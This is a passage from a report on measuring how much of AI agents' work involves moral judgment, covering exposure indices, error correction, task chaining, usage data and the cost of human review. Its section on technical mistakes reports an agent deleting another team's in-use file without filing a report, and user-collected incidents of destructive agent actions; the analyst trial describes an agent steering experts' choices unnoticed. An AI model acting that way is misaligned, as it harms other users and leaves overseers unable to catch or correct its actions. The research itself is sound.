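### Deciding which work counts as automatable

The denominator may be as uncertain as the numerator. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much estimates of AI exposure depend on researchers' choices. They had seven openly downloadable models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks, then compared the results with GPT-4's ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. One choice was how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with added software or the ability to interpret images; *GPTs are GPTs* gave half credit.

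The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, who were in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5. One version of the new index weights the seven models equally, and the other weights them to match how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

| Credit for these tasks | GPT-4 ratings | New index, equal weights | New index, matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
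| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The number of exposed workers under the GPT-4 ratings rises more than thirteenfold, although none of the ratings change. The new index, matched to Claude use, gives a higher number than the GPT-4 ratings if these tasks get no credit, and a lower one if they get half or full credit.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because it depends on how much unrealized potential should count. Researchers can reduce this problem for a moral-judgment share by giving the date it applies to, since an agent either had the necessary software on that date or didn't, though finding out may mean asking individual companies. They can publish a separate figure for software they expect later.

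The estimate also changed greatly when the models received more information and instructions. In one version of the test, they received news and research about AI, O*NET data on working conditions, and instructions to break each task into parts and find the part that limits how quickly the task can be done. With equal weights and half credit, these additions cut the number of exposed workers from 69.0 million to 39.0 million.

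The working conditions included responsibility for other people's health and safety. Mouchel and colleagues told the models not to let such information override the task itself. But if a model rated a task as less exposed because of that responsibility, the calculation would leave out some morally demanding work for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Gan's rubric for AI capability avoids this because it covers only whether a model could do the task to a professional standard and excludes law, licensing and accountability.

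Changes like these can alter the moral-judgment share even if every moral label stays the same. The exposure score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 in the GPT-4 ratings to 0.05 in the new index matched to Claude use, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Switching to the new index could therefore remove from the count a pediatrician's decision about whether to tell parents what their teenager said in confidence, and add a paralegal's document searches.

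Exposure estimates also depend on which model scores the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico applied one rubric to the same tasks with three leading models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%. Some estimates of AI's effect on local labor markets changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on which model supplied the scores.

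*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric and got more consistent results. Its main model's scores for occupations had correlations of 0.971 and 0.965 with those of two other models, which suggests that a better rubric can help a lot. But two models' scores can be highly correlated and still yield different shares of automatable work, because the share depends on how high the scores are.

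### Correcting for scoring errors

Mistakes in labeling moral judgment don't necessarily cancel out. Two rates describe a scorer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of tasks requiring moral judgment that the scorer labels correctly. Specificity is the proportion of the other tasks that it labels correctly. On average, the scorer will report:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

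The part before the plus sign is the moral judgment that the scorer finds, and the part after it is false alarms. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

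Suppose a model labels 20% of automatable tasks as requiring moral judgment, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share is 0.1/0.7, or 14%. Out of 1,000 tasks, about 143 require moral judgment, and the model correctly labels 114 of them. It also wrongly labels 86 of the other 857, for a total of 200.

With a specificity of 0.85, the corrected share drops to 8%. At 0.80 it is zero, because the model would label 20% of tasks as moral even if none of them were.

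Lee and colleagues also show when the uncorrected figure is too high. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, it is too high when the true share is below one-third and too low when the true share is above one-third. If moral judgment is fairly rare, most uncorrected estimates will probably be too high.

The correction made a large difference in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), which used a language model to search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs that people were vulnerable. It lowered the share of incidents with evidence of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with evidence of homelessness, which was rarer, from 9.7% to 2.9%.

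To estimate the two error rates, people have to label some of the same tasks as the model. Suppose they label a random sample of 200 and find that 29 require moral judgment. If the model has labeled thousands of tasks and has the error rates above, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives 14%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity.

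In this example, using only the 200 human labels would give a smaller margin, about 5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests a method called PPI++, which combines the human and model labels. It starts with the share of sampled tasks that people labeled as requiring moral judgment. It then raises that share if the model gives this label to a larger share of the full list than of the sample, and lowers it if the model gives it to a smaller share. Here it would reduce the margin to about 4 points. Thousands of model labels therefore add only a little to 200 good human ones when estimating a single overall share. They are more useful for comparing occupations, because 200 tasks spread over hundreds of occupations leave too few in each to compare.

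A correction can also fail if the error rates come from a different kind of task. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of moral tasks changes, as long as the scorer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler found that they changed when the same model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by that number, so at 0.09 it would magnify any error in the measured share about elevenfold. Researchers should therefore measure error rates on automatable tasks, not on the whole O*NET list.

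*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out that unweighted error rates give the wrong correction if a scorer makes more mistakes on items with more weight. Researchers estimating a share of working time should therefore also weight the tasks in the human-labeled sample by time.

The correction also assumes the human labels are correct, but coders can disagree widely, as Gan's did. If the model's specificity is 0.9 by one coder's labels and 0.85 by another's, the corrected shares are 14% and 8%. The margins above don't include that disagreement, so researchers should repeat the correction with each coder's labels and publish all the results.

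### Value-laden decisions in long jobs

Agents often do jobs with many steps, so even a small share of value-laden steps can affect most jobs. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of including a value-laden decision, regardless of what happens in the other steps. The chance that a 50-step job includes at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

For a 10-step job, the chance is 18%, and for a 200-step job it is 98%.

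In practice, value-laden decisions probably cluster in certain jobs. An undisputed claim for a burst pipe may need none, while a disputed one may need several. If one claim in ten involves ten value-laden decisions and the rest involve none, these decisions still make up 2% of steps on average, but only 10% of jobs include any. An insurer deciding which claims an adjuster should look at needs the percentage of jobs, which the percentage of steps doesn't provide.

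The percentage of steps that include a value-laden decision also depends on how finely a researcher divides the work. If the 50 steps are combined into 25 pairs, the chance that a given pair includes such a decision is almost 4%, almost twice the figure for a single step. The chance that the whole job includes one is still 64%.

Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. A scorer that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary steps will flag at least one step in 64% of 50-step jobs that contain no value-laden decisions. The error rate must therefore be measured for the same unit as the share, whether that is a step, a task or a whole job. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem for language models that check the work of agents handling transactions. It measured how many kinds of failure a checker caught, so it could only roughly correct the share of conversation turns that went wrong. It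 also notes that when such a checker finds no failures, this is almost no evidence about the true rate.

### Steps that agents take over because of their neighbors

The share formula treats each task separately, but companies usually hand agents a series of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that can have AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, and have a person check only the last one. If the person finds a failure, the AI repeats the whole chain.

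One of their examples has three steps. The costs are in units of a worker's time.

| Step | Cost if a person does it | Cost of checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

The AI is bad at step 2. It needs more than three attempts on average, so checking its work costs about 11.7, compared with 6 for a person to do the step. If the company decides on each step separately, it will give steps 1 and 2 to a person and step 3 to the AI, at a total cost of 35.4. But if the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the last, the expected cost is:

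4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 15.6

The AI has to run the chain about four times to get it right once, but each check costs little. So the company gives step 2 to the AI, even though a person would cost less for that step alone.

Step 2 could require moral judgment. For example, an agent might collect the documents for a water-damage claim, decide how much benefit of the doubt to give the claimant, and draft the decision letter. The model assumes that checking the final result reveals any earlier failure. That is reasonable for an error like a wrong policy number, but an adjuster who reads only a well-written denial letter may not realize that the agent gave the plumber's report too little weight. If the adjuster misses most unfair decisions, so that step 2 appears to succeed 90% of the time, the apparent cost of the chain drops to 5.2.

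Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in data on the O*NET tasks people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they had a language model arrange them. Tasks done with AI appeared in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce but still short. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, a task was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the one just before or after it was too. Whether tasks two places away were done with AI made no clear difference.

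These are correlations, and the order of the tasks is partly guesswork. Demirer and colleagues also tested business processes whose steps practitioners had recorded in order, and again found longer runs than chance would produce. But they couldn't use those processes to test the effect of neighboring steps, because too few similar steps had been done both with AI and without it.

Chaining can substantially change the share of agents' work that requires moral judgment. In the adjuster example, negotiation comes between deciding a claim and recording the payment, both of which agents can do. If the insurer also has an agent negotiate, to avoid handing the claim to a person and back, the agent will do 90% of the job. Moral judgment will then make up 39% of the agent's work (35 of 90 percentage points), up from 21%. Researchers could publish one figure for tasks that agents do well by themselves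 and another that adds the tasks companies are likely to include in a chain.

### Reporting a range

A single percentage hides all of these choices. The table shows how the adjuster's share changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Moral-judgment share |
|---|---|
| Original example, weighted by time | 21% |
| Every task counts equally | 33% |
| Deciding ambiguous claims takes twice as long | 35% |
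| Agents also negotiate settlements | 39% |
| Agents can't decide ambiguous claims well enough | 0% |

Researchers should keep this kind of range separate from the margin for sampling and scoring errors. Collecting more labels makes the margin smaller, but it doesn't help researchers decide whether to weight by time or wages. Averaging the rows of the table would give about 26%, which isn't the answer under any of the assumptions.

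Resampling is a practical way to calculate the margin. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it in a study comparing AI and human reviews of scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew a new random sample from the same papers, allowing repeats, and recalculated the measured share. It also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, which varied more if people had checked fewer items, and then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results gave the range. A study of O*NET could draw whole occupations instead of papers, because tasks in the same occupation tend to be alike.

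Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing an exposure index for policy use state the choices behind it, report the main results under plausible alternatives and let readers inspect individual ratings. Anyone estimating the share of work that requires moral judgment should do the same, and should also give the estimate's date, weights and definition of "automatable". Yin argues in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that public institutions should also be explicit about the uncertainty, because treating such unstable numbers as precise amounts to guesswork.

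The share will also need regular updates as agents improve. It would rise if they learned to negotiate settlements and fall if they learned to inspect damage. To measure how much of a change comes from better agents, researchers should recalculate the earlier figure with the same moral labels and weights, changing only which tasks count as automatable.

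## Checking the estimate against how agents are used

An estimate built from O*NET tasks covers the work agents could do. Companies hand over only some of that work, and the selection keeps changing. In the claims adjuster example, moral judgment made up about 21% of the work agents could do. Suppose the insurer gives its agent all the data recording (30% of the adjuster's time), most of the policy checks (20%) and a third of the ambiguous claims (5%). Moral judgment then makes up 5/55, or about 9%, of the agent's work.

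Records of how people use agents could supply these weights. AI companies hold most of the records, though, and they usually count tool calls or sessions, which don't correspond to O*NET's tasks.

### The mix of work

In early 2026 Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents, including its own coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

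A tool call is a single use of software by an agent, such as opening a file or running a search, so these are shares of actions, not of jobs or hours. If a typical coding job took 40 calls and a typical insurance claim took 10, coding would account for 80% of the calls even if agents handled equal numbers of each.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives slightly newer figures, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and picked which of nine activities best described the session's purpose. Writing, fixing and testing code, together with managing other agents, made up 56% of sessions. Operating software made up 17%, planning or exploring 14%, and analyzing data or writing documents 13%.

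Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and legal occupations.

A shift like this could raise the share of sessions that require moral judgment even if no kind of work came to require it more often. If 10% of analysis and writing sessions required moral judgment and 2% of the others did (both rates are invented), the overall share would have risen from 2.8% in October to 3.6% in April.

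Skill files provide evidence about agent use beyond one company's customers. These files, which people publish on the code-sharing site GitHub, contain instructions that an agent can follow to do a particular job, such as reconciling invoices. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) started with about 3.8 million skill files and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates, non-English files, files with missing or very short text, and files that a language model classified as unrelated to work.

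They then used software to represent the meaning of each skill and each of 17,951 O*NET tasks as a list of numbers, and measured how similar the skills were to the tasks. They averaged the results for each occupation, giving more weight to its more important tasks, to produce an index for 748 occupations. The index can rank occupations, but it doesn't estimate what percentage of their work agents do.

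Better-paid occupations tended to score higher among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but lower among those that require a master's degree or more. The same pattern appeared in a separate collection of skills from the Manus Skills Marketplace.

### Whether agents get less morally demanding work

The drop among highly paid, highly educated occupations might mean that people keep morally demanding work for themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that some tasks are hard to specify in advance. This is true of moral judgment, since people wouldn't need it if they had a written rule for ranking people's claims, but it is also true of other skills, such as a surgeon's hand movements. Lee and colleagues also suggest that professionals have more control over how quickly their work is turned into automated procedures.

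GitHub is also an incomplete record of what people delegate. A law firm has good reasons to keep its instructions private, and a published file might run thousands of times a day or never. Matching skills to tasks by meaning can mislead too. A skill that fills in custody forms would probably score as similar to a judge's task of deciding custody, because both descriptions are about custody.

AI companies seem to keep some decisions about who gets what from agents. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents choose research experiments, cites a risk assessment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, even though the companies report that agents write much of their code. However, an agent that prepares the figures for a budget meeting can still influence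 the decision.

Auditing is a counterexample. According to *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), audit firms already use agents, and the differences between models appear where professional norms leave room for judgment. For example, an auditor may have to decide whether to accept a company's optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills. Accepting it helps the company's managers and may hurt investors. People who challenge the agent's conclusion may have a stake in the answer and no new evidence. The same could happen when agents work on credit approvals.

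Agent use also varies widely within a broad field. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Of those who used coding agents, 97% used AI to write code, while only a third of all AI users had it draft prose. Anthropic recruited participants for a study that offered access to Claude, so the survey probably overstates how common agents were. An estimate that treated all social scientists alike would still give too much weight to education research and too little to economics.

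On this evidence, the work given to agents is probably less morally demanding than the average office job, mainly because so much of it is coding. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has scored the delegated work for moral judgment, and because coding involves more choices about people than it appears to.

### Planning and execution in coding sessions

The Claude Code study also looked at who decides what. For each session, a language model listed all the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions are about how to do it, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

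On average across sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Claude's share of all decisions also depends on how many there are of each type. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user with the average shares would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions. Claude would make the other 35, or 70% of the total.

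Anthropic sums up the division as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. The agent's decisions can still be moral ones, because how something is built can affect people as much as what is built. Suppose a benefits office asks an agent to write a program that finds duplicate applications. The office has made the planning decision, but the agent must choose how similar two applications have to be before the program flags them. A loose match catches more fraud, but it also holds up payments to relatives who share a name and an address. If nobody has set a standard, choosing the threshold means deciding how much delay for honest applicants is acceptable to prevent a given amount of fraud. That choice passes the three-question test for moral judgment, though it would probably count as execution in the Claude Code study.

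A default value in the middle of a long program might not be counted at all, because the classifying model had to recognize it as a decision before listing it, and such a default is easy to overlook. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard, so it compared its classifiers with a stronger model instead. They agreed on the majority of sessions, but both could have overlooked the same default.

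Users also had many steps to keep track of. Each prompt led to about 10 actions by Claude on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users the model rated as experts in their task got about 12 actions per prompt, compared with about 5 for novices. So the people best able to notice a questionable choice were letting the agent do more between messages.

Instructions that seem complete can still leave many choices to the agent. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and had each test the same six hypotheses about trends in market quality. The agents got noticeably different results, in part because they chose different ways to measure the same thing. Few of those choices would have involved weighing one person's claims against another's. But if the data had described benefit applicants, the choice of measure could have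 changed which applicants appeared to be in need.

### The analyst trial

Even when a person makes the final choice, an agent may have largely settled it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing caused another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to judge whether an advisory program for farmers worked, and whether the cooperative should expand it or end it.

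The analysis involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the list. The last column below shows the results of the three-question test.

| Decision | Options | Moral judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | Probably not |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' results after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much their results changed | No |
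| Farms to assess | All members, or only farms enrolled in the program | Possibly |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count farms by how much they produce | Yes, unless the cooperative has already chosen |
| Recommendation | Expand the program, or end it | Yes, if some farms gain at others' expense |

The clearest moral choice is how to weight the farms. Suppose the program raises yields by 20% on 80 small farms, which grow 20% of the crop, and lowers them by 5% on 20 large farms, which grow the rest. The average effect is a 15% gain if every farm counts equally, and zero if farms count by production. Both calculations are correct, so the analyst has to decide whether a small farmer's gain counts as much as a large farmer's loss.

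A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, even if every participant preferred the same option, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favored. In other words, participants chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favored it and 14% when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 percentage points.

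Many participants had probably not formed an opinion when the agent gave its own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, the agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

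The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its support for an option made participants 17 percentage points more likely to choose it, but that result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from only the options the agent had favored on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

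Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager reading those explanations would have had little reason to suspect how much the agent contributed. Checking for mistakes would not have helped either, because both options were defensible.

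The 86% figure may not apply to agents in general. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The study used only one task, and participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Participants also had no real farmers to answer to, and people might think harder about a choice that could take away someone's livelihood. The 86% combines four decisions, most of them technical, so it doesn't measure how often participants followed the agent on weighting alone.

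The trial also had no human adviser for comparison. People often follow whoever speaks first and confidently, so a persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect. KIberblick links the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion, which psychologists described long before AI agents existed. But one AI model may advise thousands of people, far more than a colleague would. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Gao and Xiao's agents varied much more, so this consistency may depend on the task. If a model consistently favors weighting by production, though, many analysts who each believe they are using their own judgment could end up favoring large farms.

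Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who use agents still make the decisions that matter. In the trial, the experts had the authority to make every decision, but a coin flip predicted most of their choices. This is a reason for caution about the Claude Code study's finding that users made 70% of planning decisions. If Claude recommends weighting by production and the user replies "fine, do that", a classifier could reasonably credit the decision to the user. Counting who made the final decision may overstate how much of the judgment came from people.

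### Measuring the share in actual use

These studies use different denominators, so their percentages can't simply be combined into an estimate of how much of agents' work requires moral judgment.

| Source | What it counts | Whose use it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early 2026 study, reported by The Decoder | Tool calls | Customers of Anthropic's public API |
| Anthropic's study of coding sessions | Sessions, and decisions within them | People using Claude Code interactively |
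| Lee and colleagues' GitHub study | Published skill files | People who share their instructions publicly |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial | Set decisions in one analysis | 50 recruited professionals |

The early 2026 study found that when Claude Code stopped on its own to ask the user something, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and another 11% were to get approval before acting. The 35% figure is a less direct measure of judgment than it looks. These are percentages of stops, so they exclude choices that Claude made without asking. Many of the choices it did offer were presumably technical, such as which of two software libraries to use.

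To measure the share directly, researchers could take a random sample of completed agent jobs, list the decisions in each and apply the three-question test. They should publish both the percentage of decisions that require moral judgment and the percentage of jobs that contain at least one such decision. They could also record who first suggested the chosen option and whether the user saw an alternative, which would help distinguish judgments users made themselves from agents' judgments they approved.

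The sample should include agents that run without anyone typing instructions along the way. Anthropic excluded such agents from its session study, although they account for a substantial share of Claude Code activity. An agent that processes insurance claims overnight might make hundreds of decisions without a user taking part in any of them.

Even a careful study of Claude would cover only the people and companies that use it. An insurer's agent wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records if it ran on another company's model, or on a model the insurer had downloaded to its own computers. If the agent's instructions were private, it wouldn't appear in the GitHub data either. AI companies could make their figures comparable by using the same definition of a decision and the same test for moral judgment. But when an agent runs on a firm's own computers, that firm may be the only one with the records.

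## Deciding where agents can work without close oversight

Suppose an insurer finds from its records that only 2% of the claims its agent handles include a value-laden decision. The insurer can't decide from that figure alone whether to leave the agent unsupervised, because it doesn't measure how much harm the agent's mistakes could do. An agent that deletes old claim files makes no moral judgments, but if it deletes the wrong file, the file may be unrecoverable. An agent that gives $10 vouchers to unhappy customers has to judge all day who deserves one, though its mistakes do little harm.

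The insurer also needs to know how much a mistake costs, whether anyone can undo it, how likely someone is to notice it, and how often the agent makes one.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule combines most of this information. Having a person review each claim before the decision takes effect is worthwhile when

p × q × L × k > c

Here p is the chance that a claim includes a value-laden decision, and q is the chance that the agent gets that decision wrong. L is the loss from a wrong decision, k is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects it, and c is the cost of the review.

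Suppose p is 2%, q is 10% and L is $5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $5,000, or $10 per claim. A review that costs $4 per claim therefore breaks even if the reviewer catches 40% of the wrong decisions. A reviewer who catches 60% saves $6 per claim, but one who tends to defer to the agent and catches only 20% saves $2.

The moral-judgment share affects only p. Suppose 0.5% of disability claims include a value-laden decision, and a mistake costs $50,000. With the same q and k, each review saves $15 on average. If 30% of voucher requests include such a decision and a mistake costs $10, each review saves 18 cents on average. The disability claims need review much more, even though value-laden decisions are 60 times as common among the voucher requests.

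L is lower when mistakes can be undone. If half of the claimants whom the agent wrongly refuses get their money on appeal, the average loss falls to about $2,500, and the review saves only $3. But an appeals process helps only people who suspect a mistake, know they can appeal, and have time to do it. Some mistakes are easy to notice, such as a payment to a closed bank account, which bounces within days. But someone who receives a polite, well-argued refusal may never realize that it was unfair.

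The rule leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer overturns one in 50 of the agent's correct value-laden decisions, and each reversal also costs $5,000, the extra loss is 0.02 × 0.90 × $5,000 × 0.02, or $1.80 per claim. This reduces the net saving from $6 to $4.20, barely more than the review costs.

The insurer should also apply the rule to each kind of claim separately. In the example, all the value-laden decisions might be in the one claim in ten that someone disputes. Reviewing a disputed claim would then save $60, and reviewing any other claim would save nothing.

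Estimating q is hard because moral judgment, by definition, has no settled standard for checking the answer. An insurer could give a panel of experienced adjusters the full files for a sample of decisions and count a decision as wrong if most of the panel would overturn it. If the panel splits evenly, it makes little sense to call the agent's decision a mistake. Adjusters may share a bias toward the company, so the panel should include people who represent claimants. L should likewise include claimants' losses, though an insurer may count only its own.

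### Technical mistakes

The same calculation works for technical mistakes if the chance of a mistake replaces p × q. Suppose the agent enters the wrong bank account number on 0.3% of claims, each mistake loses $5,000, and a reviewer who compares the numbers catches 90% of them. The review saves $13.50 per claim, more than twice as much as checking for moral mistakes did.

But software can compare account numbers for far less than $4, because there is a right answer to check them against. So some technical work needs checking, but not by a person. A person is more useful when nobody thought to write a check in advance.

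*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes, for example, a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. It could have avoided harming that team by checking whether anyone was using the file, without having to rank the teams' claims.

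Similar things seem to happen outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of agents misbehaving from users' public posts. A language model classified 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and almost 79% as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went well. The collection therefore can't provide an error rate for the review rule, but it shows that agents can do serious damage in work that is mostly technical.

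### Building risk into estimates of automation

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) tried to account for how serious mistakes would be when estimating how much work companies will automate. They had four language models score O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities for feasibility and risk. Feasibility runs from 0, where a person has to be involved, to 3, where a language model can do the activity without any tools. Risk runs from 1, for mistakes like an easily fixed typo, to 5, for mistakes that could kill someone or bankrupt the company.

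A formula turns each pair of scores into an automation index between 0 and 1:

| | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility 3** | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Feasibility 2** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Feasibility 1** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Feasibility 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A risk of 4, which covers lawsuits and major safety incidents, caps the index at 0.3 however capable the AI is. A risk of 5 sets it to zero. Each task then gets the index of its lowest-scoring activity, so one dangerous step keeps a person involved in the whole task.

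By this measure, 51.4% of the 923 occupations scored below 0.3, and only 4.4% scored 0.6 or higher. Gao and Huang conclude that risk protects many jobs from automation. That conclusion follows partly from the caps, which they chose rather than measured. When they tried looser and stricter caps, the ranking of occupations barely changed (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the original). But the index for a fully feasible activity with a risk of 4 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 with the looser caps and fell to zero with the stricter ones. A company deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs to know which of those values is right, and it can't learn that from the ranking.

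Gao and Huang also had 31 experts rate 100 of the activities. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most about risk, the models' average rating was 2.51, compared with 2.69 for technology experts and 2.86 for experts in risk and management. Gao and Huang attribute the gap to experience of being accountable for mistakes, which a language model doesn't have.

That may be right, but the experts didn't see more risk everywhere. On the 49 activities where the models agreed, the models averaged 3.80 and the risk and management experts averaged 3.65. In both groups of activities, the experts' averages were closer to 3, the middle of the scale. This pattern could also appear if people avoid extreme ratings or if their disagreements average out.

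The index is less useful for moral judgment. The instructions to the models listed "critical moral and legal final decisions" as needing a person, so any activity that a model classified as one got a feasibility of 0 and an index of 0, whatever the stakes. Because these scores follow from the instructions, they can't be evidence that AI is bad at such decisions. The same is true of the exposure rubric in *GPTs are GPTs*, which ruled out decisions about people's livelihoods.

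Moral decisions that the models didn't recognize could have the opposite problem. Data scientists had the highest index of any occupation, 0.71. Gao and Huang say that mistakes in such work, like a buggy line of code, are usually correctable. This is true of a program that crashes, but one that wrongly marks honest benefit applications as duplicates can run for months before anyone connects it with the late payments.

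### How a reviewer's attention fades

Keeping a person involved helps only if that person keeps paying attention. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, mapped what could go wrong when companies use agents. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, write up to five risk scenarios for each of 2,078 computer tasks from the list in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, for a total of 8,356. Forty-five workers each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios about their own kind of job, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5.

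Erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, were the largest category, at 30.6%. The model labeled 88% of these scenarios high or critical in severity. In 69.5% of them, the agent was assisting a person who could have stopped the mistake but acted on it instead.

Another 21.3% described people losing skills from relying on an agent. Most of these were about oversight. In 17.0% of all scenarios, workers stopped questioning or checking the agent's output, or stopped forming their own judgment about it. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this risk is easy to miss because it builds up slowly. The model rated 79% of the skill-loss scenarios as having only limited severity.

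In the claims example, k would drift from 0.6 toward 0.2 while the insurer kept paying $4 for every review. The drift might not take long, since within about an hour professionals in the analyst trial mostly adopted whichever option the agent favored.

The percentages describe the scenarios GPT-4o mini wrote, not how often such problems occur at work. The prompt included instructions to consider how people interact with agents as well as technical failures and wider effects, which probably increased the number of scenarios about overreliance. The categories also don't isolate moral mistakes. Discriminatory outcomes made up 4.2% of the scenarios, but an agent that misreads a file and unfairly refuses a claim could appear under erroneous actions.

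An insurer can measure k itself by occasionally adding a deliberately unfair refusal to the cases a reviewer checks and seeing whether the reviewer stops it. It should keep doing this, since a reviewer who catches most of them in the first month may not after a year.

### Whether agents' own judgment could replace review

A $4 review stops being worthwhile once the agent gets fewer than about 7% of value-laden decisions wrong, if the other figures in the example stay the same. Recent tests of agents' behavior can't show whether any agent meets that standard, because they mostly measure whether agents break rules.

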